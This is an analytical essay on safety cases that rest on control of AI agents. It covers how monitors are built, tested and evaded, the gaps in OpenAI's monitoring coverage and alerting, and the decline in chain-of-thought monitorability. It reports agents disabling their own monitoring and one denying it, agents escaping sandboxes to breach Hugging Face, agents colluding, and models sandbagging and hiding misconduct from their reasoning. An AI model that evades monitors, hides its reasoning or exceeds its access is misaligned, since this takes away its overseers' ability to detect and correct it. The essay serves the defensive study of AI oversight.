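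The premise fails if the agent can think of a plan that the red team can't. Clymer and colleagues reply that the red team knows the safeguards in detail, can learn from failed attacks and try again, and can use AI itself. They think these advantages could be enough against moderately capable agents. An agent that does better work than any human might also devise better evasion plans than any human could, although it could use only part of its computing time for them without neglecting its assigned work. Clymer and colleagues also expect monitoring to become difficult when agents do work that people can't easily check.

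Assuming that the agent will choose the best plan makes every weakness in the earlier premises more serious. If a blind spot covers 20% of randomly chosen attempts, an agent that knows about it will use it every time. A patient agent might also wait until the people who answer alerts have gone home. The company should therefore estimate $h$ from the most successful attacks the red team has found, not from an average over ordinary sessions.

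The last premise is that the safeguards will stay as effective as they were when the company tested them. Agents can weaken safeguards while doing ordinary tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did this to internal safety monitoring, and that one later denied it. The coding agent works on the company's own code, which may include the monitor's code. The company should keep the monitor outside the agent's permissions and regularly send staged attempts through the live system to check that the alerts still arrive.

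New models can also be harder to monitor than old ones. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's response to a fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability (how reliably monitors can detect unwanted behaviour from what the model writes and does). OpenAI expects that if later generations show similar falls, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current monitoring. A company that replaces the model in its coding agent in the third month would therefore need to repeat the red team's work, even if the monitors have not changed.

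Developers can themselves make misconduct harder for monitors to detect. If a model receives less reward in training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, and OpenAI says it has seen this happen. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore keeps the sample and leaves the reward unchanged. It gives up a direct way of discouraging misconduct so that monitors can still detect it. That seems sensible for a company that relies on a control argument, if it has another way to train out the behaviour.

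### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) is the most detailed account so far of how a developer monitors its own agents. It describes a four-layer system in which lightweight checks screen a large amount of activity and more intensive ones look closely at what remains. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what each layer does.

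The screening layer consists of probes that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag as many possible problems as they can, even though this causes many false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company does this because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

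The 5% sample directly addresses the problem of a shared blind spot, but it works slowly. If the probes miss a single harmful act, the sample has a one in twenty chance of including it. If they miss the same kind of act 60 times, the chance of including at least one rises to about 95%. The sample can therefore reveal that the probes are failing repeatedly, provided that the next layer detects the harm in the sampled acts, but it will rarely stop a one-off leak.

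The next layer is a reviewer, a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. The company is moving towards checking these at least every 30 minutes.

If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's available records, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for cases where someone may have to step in, and another for alignment, which collects behaviour worth studying even when there is no immediate danger.

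An automated investigator makes a final check on sensitive work, which includes internal coding, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's conversation with network logs, other system records and earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison matters for the independence of the monitors because an agent can write a misleading account of its own work, but would also have to alter the network logs to deceive the investigator.

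The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some also pause the work automatically. But Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running live alerts around the clock for everything. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can reach staff at any hour. Alerts from most other work go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes.

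This gap matters for our example because OpenAI's internal Codex traffic closely resembles the coding agent's work. The system covers all of that traffic, and the reviewer may well detect a leak, but without a live alert, the company would have to rely on containment or an automatic pause to stop it. An owner who copied this arrangement would have some evidence for coverage and detection but very little for response.

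The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with most work by models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. A version of the system also monitors some outside customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models. That version can pause a conversation, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. A safety case for internal use can't simply be applied to customers' use, because the response differs even where the monitors are similar.

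The detection premise has less public evidence. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but Diario TI found no detection rates in OpenAI's account. OpenAI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two other GPT-5.6 models, though part of that advantage came from instructions the company had tuned for Sol. Outsiders can't assign a value to $h$ without knowing what share of covert tasks a monitor flags.

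Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computation. In August 2026, before it described the four layers, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation that the monitored models use to produce their output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computation it monitors. If the share were half, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's critical level of hacking ability.

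### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, were running on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Diario TI, drawing on OpenAI's reports, says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its platform, and later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

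The coverage premise failed completely, because OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running during these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations as part of the explanation. A developer with an excellent monitor could have suffered the same breach if the monitor was not running, so the incident provides no evidence about whether a monitor would have recognised the agents' activity.

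The gap was dangerous because models under development may not have finished their safety training, and a test of hacking ability gives them a reason to attack systems and the tools to do it. A control argument for a test needs the same premises as one for real use, even though a company might regard the test as a safe exercise and think of monitoring as a safeguard for agents at work.

Containment failed at several points. The agents reached the internet, then another company's systems, and then a protected part of OpenAI's systems. The barriers between agents also failed. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The "many sessions" branch of the coding agent's claim tree covers this kind of failure, which a safety case that examined one session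 at a time would have missed.

Because there was no alert, the response came after the harm. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. They may not have wanted to harm Hugging Face. This supports leaving intent out of a control argument, since safeguards strong enough to stop a hostile agent would also have stopped these agents.

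*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, begun on July 21, that examined how much agent activity the monitoring system covered and whether agents could disable it. The exercise found a number of new weaknesses beyond those the incident had revealed. It tested the version in use up to July 21, not the later changes.

### The replay and the September alert

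OpenAI has since replayed the records of the July incident with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity" before the agents reached outside services.

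The result is good evidence that the July gap no longer exists for similar incidents, but weaker evidence about different ones. OpenAI expanded the system because of what happened in July, so its engineers knew what these agents had done before they tested whether the monitors would notice. The monitors may also catch behavior the engineers haven't seen before, but this test doesn't prove it. Diario TI also points out that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

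Lessons from one incident can carry over to others, as they did when OpenAI built tests from the failures of its long-running model. To find out whether they did here, the company could withhold some incidents from the people who design the monitors and replay those incidents later. It could also ask an outside red team to stage a kind of attack the designers have not seen.

A replay also tests coverage and detection only against a fixed series of actions, whichever incident is chosen. The agents in the records were not responding to the new monitors. An agent that knew about the monitors might have behaved differently from the start, and the best-plan premise is about such an agent.

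The replay also stops at the alert, and whether 30 hours would have been enough depends on when somebody read it. The July agents were in an evaluation, and according to Diario TI, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake a responder at night. An alert at six on a Friday evening might wait until nine on Monday morning. That is 63 hours, about twice the margin in the replay. An automatic pause would remove the problem, but OpenAI has one for only some critical alerts.

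The September incident tested the response during a training run, when a model found a way to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its containment, and resumed on October 1.

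Containment failed again, but this time coverage, detection and the start of the response all worked. This is an improvement on July, and it is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. But it is a single case, and a system that detected only one breach in twenty could have caught it by luck. Any breach that the monitors missed would also be absent from OpenAI's account. The incident also happened during the kind of work for which OpenAI keeps live alerts on at all hours.

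Eighteen minutes was fast enough for the July breach, which took hours to become serious, but it would be far too slow to stop the coding agent from sending a file, which it can do in two seconds.

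## Measuring whether a monitor would catch a covert task

To support the detection premise, the coding agent's owner needs to know how often its monitors would notice an agent working towards a leak. The company has to stage covert tasks, which are unauthorised tasks that an agent pursues while appearing to do its assigned one, and count how many its monitors flag. It can't measure this from ordinary use, because a leak that every monitor missed would leave no alert to count.

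In the basic experiment, the tester gives the agent an assigned task and a hidden one. A coding agent might have to repair a failing program and also send a dummy restricted file to an outside address without attracting attention. A monitor, usually another language model, then reads the record of the session and gives it a suspicion score. The tester tells the monitor only about the assigned task. The tester also has the agent do the assigned task alone, which produces harmless records for comparison, and chooses a score above which a record is flagged. The catch rate is the share of covert tasks that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless records flagged.

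Lowering a monitor's flagging threshold raises both its catch rate and its false alarm rate, and a monitor that flags everything catches every covert task. A catch rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

### METR's experiment

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports a prototype of this experiment with six assigned tasks and nine hidden ones. The assigned tasks range from looking up an Austrian vote count, which takes a person about two minutes, to a machine-learning exercise that takes hours. The hidden tasks include copying a line of text into a particular file, installing a software package with a known severe flaw, and solving a puzzle that takes a person about two hours. METR set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of harmless runs.

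METR's main measure is the share of runs in which the agent completes the hidden task and the monitor doesn't flag it, so it depends on both the agent's skill and the monitor's. If an agent completes the hidden task in 40% of runs and the monitor misses half of those, the measure is 20%. With a better agent that completes it in 90% of runs, the measure rises to 45%, although the monitor still misses half. METR therefore also reports results for the successful runs alone. This reduces the effect of agents refusing some hidden tasks, as OpenAI's o3-pro often did.

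METR found that more capable monitors caught more covert tasks and that more capable agents were caught less often. It measured capability with its time horizons. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the agent's chance of going uncaught tended to rise with the ratio of its time horizon to the monitor's. If the company upgrades its coding agent and keeps the old monitor, the catch rate will probably fall.

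METR also tested how much seeing the agent's chain of thought helps monitors. Monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful covert tasks on average when they saw only its actions and outputs, and 80% when they also saw its reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% and 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain the smaller gain, and the two sets of runs were not directly comparable.

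METR first reported a rise from 39% to 92% for GPT-5, corrected it a week later to a rise from 30% to 88%, and corrected it to the present figures in July 2026. In a safety case based on either earlier version, the estimated benefit of the reasoning text would have been about twice what METR now reports.

The transcripts help explain the misses. Weak monitors sometimes failed to detect the hidden task. More often, a monitor detected the odd behaviour but classified it as legitimate. GPT-4o, for example, detected that an agent had downloaded a tool for finding security weaknesses but judged that this could be part of the assigned task. GPT-5 as a monitor caught nearly every successful run of the longer and more obvious hidden tasks. It mostly failed when the agent could work out the answer in reasoning hidden from the monitor and then only had to write a number or a few words.

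METR doubts that a monitor should be expected to catch such cases, and wants to test two abilities separately in future. The first is taking a forbidden action without being noticed, where the action leaves a trace that a perfect monitor could find. The second is thinking about a forbidden subject without showing it, which matters for sandbagging because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. The owner of the coding agent is mainly concerned with the first, because getting a file out requires an action.

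The results are too uncertain to use directly in a safety case. METR had only 120 harmless runs to set a threshold with, so about six of them determined where it fell, and the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. In the worst cases, the margin of error on the uncaught share spanned about 50 percentage points. METR also found no convincing link between the length of a task and how easy it was to monitor, which it attributes to the small set of tasks.

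### OpenAI's three kinds of test

A monitor may miss a covert task because the monitor is poor or because the record contains too little evidence. OpenAI has concentrated on the second problem. Its December 2025 introduction to the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* measures a model's monitorability with three kinds of test.

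In an intervention test, they change the prompt and see whether the model's reasoning reveals that the change affected its answer. They might add a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer B. Suppose the model chooses B in 30% of attempts without the hint and 60% with it. The hint then accounts for at least

$$\frac{0.60-0.30}{0.60}=50\%$$

of the B answers it gave with the hint. Nobody can tell which ones, so the monitor gets full marks for catches if it detects the hint's influence in at least half of them.

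A process test uses a problem with only a few known routes to the right answer. If the model gets the answer right, it must have taken one of them, and the monitor has to find that route in the reasoning. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to detect a property that the tester can establish from the result alone. For example, the tester gives the model a programming task that it can pass only by cheating, and checks whether the monitor notices the cheating when the model passes.

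Intervention tests are sensitive to chance. If a hint has no effect, the model will still choose B slightly more often with the hint in about half of all comparisons, and the test will then penalize the monitor for missing an influence that did not exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, fixed this by using 60% of the attempts at each question to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the rest to score the monitor.

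The correction changed one of OpenAI's own results. Monitorability on a sandbagging test had seemed to fall late in a large training run, which would be a worrying sign of hidden reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little to detect. After the correction, too few questions remained to report a score.

OpenAI released most of the tests for other developers to use. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open*, a critique from August 2026, found further problems with them. In its run of the hint test on three open models, on average only 3% to 5% of the questions in one set of 500 showed a strong enough effect to count. Different questions counted for different models, so a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect a difference in the questions.

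Some of the "impossible" programming tasks also turned out to be possible. For one task, the test's designers set a limit of 96 characters by scaling down the length of a 1,317-character model answer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. If the tester counts that solution as cheating, a monitor that correctly lets it pass will appear to have missed a cheat, and the measured catch rate will be too low.

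The critique also argues that only outcome-property tests provide information about detecting misbehaviour. That seems right for a safety case. A model that openly credits a professor's hint has no reason to conceal it, so its openness is weak evidence about how it would write while leaking a file.

### One score for two kinds of error

OpenAI summarises a monitor's performance with a score called g-mean squared. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is the catch rate $c$ multiplied by the share of harmless activity that the monitor correctly passes. If $f$ is the false alarm rate, the score is

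$$c \times (1-f).$$

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, one that flags records at random scores at most 0.25, and only a perfect one scores 1. The score is useful for comparing how informative two models' reasoning is because a developer can't improve it just by moving the threshold to an extreme.

But it gives a missed covert task and a false alarm equal weight, and a safety case needs to weight them differently. The two monitors below have the same score.

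| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| g-mean squared | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Missed, of 1,000 covert tasks | 100 | 10 |
| Flagged, of 1,000 harmless records | 10 | 100 |

Monitor A misses ten times as many covert tasks as monitor B but raises fewer false alarms. The company should choose B if a single leak would be a disaster and it can pause a session with little disruption. A would be better in practice if every alert goes to one tired engineer, who may not read the real alerts among B's false alarms. The safety case should give each monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the company will use.

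Catch rates can also show how much a monitor relies on the model's reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports catch rates for three monitors: one that sees only the reasoning, one that sees only the actions, and one that sees both. If the monitor that sees both catches 95% and the action monitor catches 93%, monitoring would still work almost as well if the reasoning became less informative. If the action monitor catches only 50%, the company's control argument depends heavily on the model continuing to write what it thinks.

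*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes two measures that take less work. Legibility is whether a person can follow the model's reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can grade both from a standard prompt, so a developer can check them before every release. The paper warns that the measures describe how a model writes by default and can't replace tests against a model that tries to evade the monitor.

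The tester should also check that each run's log preserves what the monitor saw, as Solozobov suggests, because an incomplete log can make a good monitor look poor.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

False alarm rates that look low in a test can be far too high in use, because almost everything an agent does is harmless. Suppose the coding agent produces a million harmless records during the deployment window and ten that contain a covert task. A monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate flags nine of the ten and 1,000 of the million. The share of alerts that are real is

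$$\frac{10\times 0.9}{10\times 0.9+1{,}000{,}000\times 0.001}=\frac{9}{1{,}009}\approx 0.9\%.$$

A reviewer who opens an alert has less than a one in a hundred chance of finding anything. Reading every alert at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, which a company can manage over six months. But at the 5% false alarm rate in METR's experiment, there would be about 50,000 alerts, which would take more than 4,000 hours to read, or two people working full-time for a year. After several hundred false alarms, reviewers will probably also read less carefully, and the company would catch less than the test suggests.

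For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise only nine false alarms per million harmless records. The company would also find it hard to show that its monitor was this accurate. By the rule of three, the company would need more than 300,000 harmless records without a false alarm, compared with the 120 harmless runs METR had.

A second monitor can reduce reviewers' load by checking the first one's alerts, as the later layers do in OpenAI's system. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real alerts, reviewers receive about ten false alarms and eight or nine real alerts. The overall catch rate falls from 90% to 85.5%. The company also has to test the second monitor on records that the first one flagged. The harmless records among them have already looked suspicious once, so the second monitor will probably dismiss fewer of them than it would in a test on ordinary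 sessions.

A 90% catch rate guarantees little when the agent makes several attempts. In the same example, if the misses are independent, the chance of catching all ten covert tasks is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The monitor is much more useful if the company stops the agent at the first real alert, but to do that, the company must be able to pick that alert out from a thousand others.

### Why monitors read the reasoning

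*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies, AISI and other groups, explains why the reasoning text is useful and why it may not stay useful. Current models need to write out intermediate steps to solve hard problems, much as a person needs paper for long division. They also tend to write down what they are thinking even when they don't need to. The first reason is more reliable for a control argument, because it should apply even to an agent that would prefer to keep its plans private. The second is a habit that training could change.

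The reasoning text does not have to include everything the model computed. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning. Monitoring fails if the text leaves out something the monitor needs, or includes it in a form the monitor can't interpret.

Models' written reasoning often omits things that influenced their answers. In an Anthropic study from April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). One explanation is that the models had settled on the answer before they began to write, in which case monitors should do well on tasks that require written reasoning. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When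 CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that for two small models, monitoring was imperfect even on questions where the model gave the hinted answer only when it reasoned in writing.

Grading a model's chain of thought during training can make it less informative, so OpenAI tries to avoid it. The company has nevertheless done it by accident while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI checked and found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

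Changes to a model's design can have a similar effect. Some designs let a model do more computation before it writes each word. Recurrent depth, for instance, passes the model's intermediate results through the same layers several times. The more the model can work out this way, the less it has to write. As models improve, they also need written steps for fewer tasks. When OpenAI tracked two large training runs in 2025, monitorability held up overall, but on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the model wrote less and monitors did worse.

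Cost can also lead companies to choose models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor. But the long reasoning uses more computing power, as Inc. Russia points out, which gives companies with millions of requests a reason to prefer the model that writes less.

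### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results on whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. It introduced a measure, controllability, which is the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't do this would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the other models tested stayed below 10%, and reinforcement learning seemed to reduce controllability further.

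Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that monitorability had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. (The GPT-5.4 figure comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so it doesn't belong in the same series.)

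The decline also showed in catch rates. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", where a full-context monitor sees both reasoning and actions. Much of this seems to come from Astra writing less. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model wrote no reasoning at all in some of OpenAI's simulated attacks, which would leave a monitor that read only the reasoning with nothing to judge.

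OpenAI points out that the worst results come from adversarial tests, in which researchers tell the model to evade the monitors. Astra behaved better than its predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests. But a control argument assumes an adversarial agent, so the adversarial results are the relevant evidence for it.

Monitors that read actions were much more effective. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the system card at length, they did better on Astra than on earlier models. It also reports that close monitoring of actions was hard to evade even when the researchers gave Astra a step-by-step guide to the hidden task. In another test, Astra had to solve a hidden maths problem that required written reasoning, and a monitor with access to everything detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs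 little reasoning.

*astra is hard to monitor* disputes this conclusion. An agent can write notes that help with a forbidden task without mentioning its purpose. The maths test was also easier for the monitor because it had been told to look for an unrelated maths problem. Even if OpenAI is right, uploading a file needs almost no reasoning, so the coding agent's owner should rely mainly on monitoring its actions and use its reasoning as a second source of evidence.

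Outside checks were incomplete because AISI ran out of time to test how well Astra could get past monitors as an agent. AISI did estimate the length of maths problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning, and the result was well above the trend for earlier GPT models. It cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Exame reports that in a later AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, the opposite of what METR found for GPT-5. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain the result, so the result does not show that reasoning text generally harms monitoring. A plausible explanation is that the agent's reasoning gave the monitor an innocent account of actions it would otherwise have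 questioned. The two models also come from the same family and may share blind spots. AISI could not easily check this with another company's model, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

The company can run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, and investigate if either raises an alert. It would then miss no more than the better monitor would miss alone, though it would have more false alarms to read.

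The decline also makes good behaviour harder to verify, since some of the drop in Astra's misalignment flags may be due to misbehaviour that nobody saw. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to add that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting an absence of observed failures.

### What drives the decline

OpenAI staff attributed the fall to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to grading of its reasoning or changes in its design. *astra is hard to monitor* replies that the fall was larger than expected from past progress, and that Astra does use a small amount of recurrent depth. The cause matters for a safety case because a developer could undo a mistake in training or design, but if the cause is intelligence, every more intelligent agent will be harder to monitor.

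*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) measured two things that should make monitoring harder: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it controls the reasoning it does write. Models that learned to predict text better in their initial training were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over written reasoning, although reinforcement learning had reduced it in the March study.

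Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, and they call both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia notes that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. A high controllability score is therefore a reason to repeat the monitoring experiment, but it can't replace a measured catch rate.

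Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative, including one trained against a monitor. A developer would still need to show that the benefit survives in a frontier model told to hide a task.

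### Whether the test tasks are as hard to notice as real ones

A catch rate measured on test tasks supports a claim about real leaks only if the test tasks are at least as hard to notice. An average can also hide a low catch rate on subtle leaks, which matter most. Suppose 80% of the staged leaks are clumsy and the monitor catches 98% of them, but it catches only 30% of the subtle ones that make up the rest. The overall catch rate is 84%, but the monitor would catch only 30% of the leaks from an agent that always chose the subtle kind.

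An 80% catch rate in METR's experiment can't serve as an estimate for the coding agent's leaks, because the rate for leaks could be higher or lower. METR's agents weren't specially trained or prompted to hide what they were doing and often behaved very suspiciously, so a determined agent might be caught less often. But some of the hidden tasks left almost nothing for a monitor to detect, while a leak produces network traffic, and a monitor that reads the traffic might do better than METR's monitors did.

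The company that owns the coding agent could start by staging leaks along each route in its claim tree: direct uploads, files placed in published packages and messages to engineers. A red team that knows the safeguards would try to make these leaks hard to notice. The company would then report the catch rate for each route and use the lowest one in its safety case. It should also stage careless leaks, because a monitor trained to look for deceit may not flag an agent that openly explains a bad shortcut.

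A company can check whether its staged leaks are realistic by comparing them with real incidents. If monitors give the staged leaks much higher suspicion scores than the records of real incidents, the test is too easy. But the company only knows about incidents that somebody noticed, so staged leaks that match them may still be easier to catch than the incidents it missed.

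## How the weight of each kind of evidence changes as abilities grow

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues predicted that as AI improved, developers would rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference to AI advisers. An inability argument works only while the agent is weak, but a control argument can cover a stronger agent as long as people and monitors can still follow what it does. Once an agent could get past any safeguard the company can build, the company has to show that the agent wouldn't try.

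In 2024, developers were at the start of this sequence. AISI wrote that year that existing models lacked the abilities needed for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of ability were enough. Two years later, such tests are enough to support far fewer safety claims.

Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful AI. None got full marks. The best overall were monitoring, "externalized reasoning" (the agent has to think in text that people can read) and testbeds, in which developers test their methods on models built to misbehave. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has since proved less informative than its predecessor's, so one of the best-rated arguments for use in the later stages is getting weaker as developers come to need it.

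### What developers can still rule out

A developer may have shown that a model cannot do something dangerous, the developer may be unable to rule out the ability, or someone may have seen the model do it. Which of these is true depends on the domain and, within each domain, on how hard the act is.

In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its "High" threshold for cyberattack abilities. Ten months later, in September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical". According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led tests, and had built working exploits. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had determined on August 7 that the upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. For about four weeks, OpenAI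 could neither rule out these abilities nor confirm them. That is very little time to build safeguards if a company has put them off until it needs them.

A model's classification also determines when its safeguards must be ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a "High" model before deploying it. For a "Critical" model, it must also do so during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

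AI models have continued to get better at hacking. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports on an OpenAI test built from flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular also found that the new model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. One let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission.

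One claim of inability still holds: no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and none solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. This is useful evidence about the best-defended systems, but the sample is small. A model that fails once at each of 15 equally hard challenges could still have a true success rate as high as about 18%.

AISI's simulated networks show how quickly a test can become too easy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the newest one, Zero Energy, the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use a solved network to confirm that later models have the same ability, but not to measure how much further they have advanced or to support a claim of inability. To make such a claim again, AISI would have to build harder networks faster than models learn to solve them.

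For chemical and biological weapons, developers still claim that models lack the most dangerous ability. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "High" but not "Critical", so it denies that they could open new routes to severe harm. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic similarly judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It also judged that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

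This claim is harder to check than the one about hacking. A tester can give an agent a copy of a server to attack but can't ask it to produce a novel weapon, so the developer has to infer the model's ability from questions and partial tasks. The results can conflict, as OpenAI's and Sequitur Research's did for GPT-6.2 Astra. On OpenAI's tests for the "Critical" level, the model made only small net progress. The commentator thezvi doubts that the model deserves a "Critical" rating in biology but isn't sure. "Cannot rule out" is probably the better description for help with known weapons, and the claim about novel ones depends heavily on judgement.

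OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement, the ability to contribute to building better AI. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that does. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released with it, remains below the threshold even though it scored 50.5% on the Chrome test, almost as high as Astra. A developer therefore can't infer from a low score in one domain that a model is weak in another. OpenAI hasn't placed either model at "Critical" for self-improvement, so it still claims that they lack that more dangerous level of ability.

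The best evidence that agents cannot self-replicate has expired. METR's judgement that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for self-replication covered development only until May 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks can't distinguish an 18-hour horizon from a 60-hour one, so METR would need longer tasks to make the same argument again. A developer relying on that argument should now say that it cannot rule out self-replication, though this doesn't show that any model can survive and spread on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face completed parts of the task by obtaining credentials and gaining access to servers.

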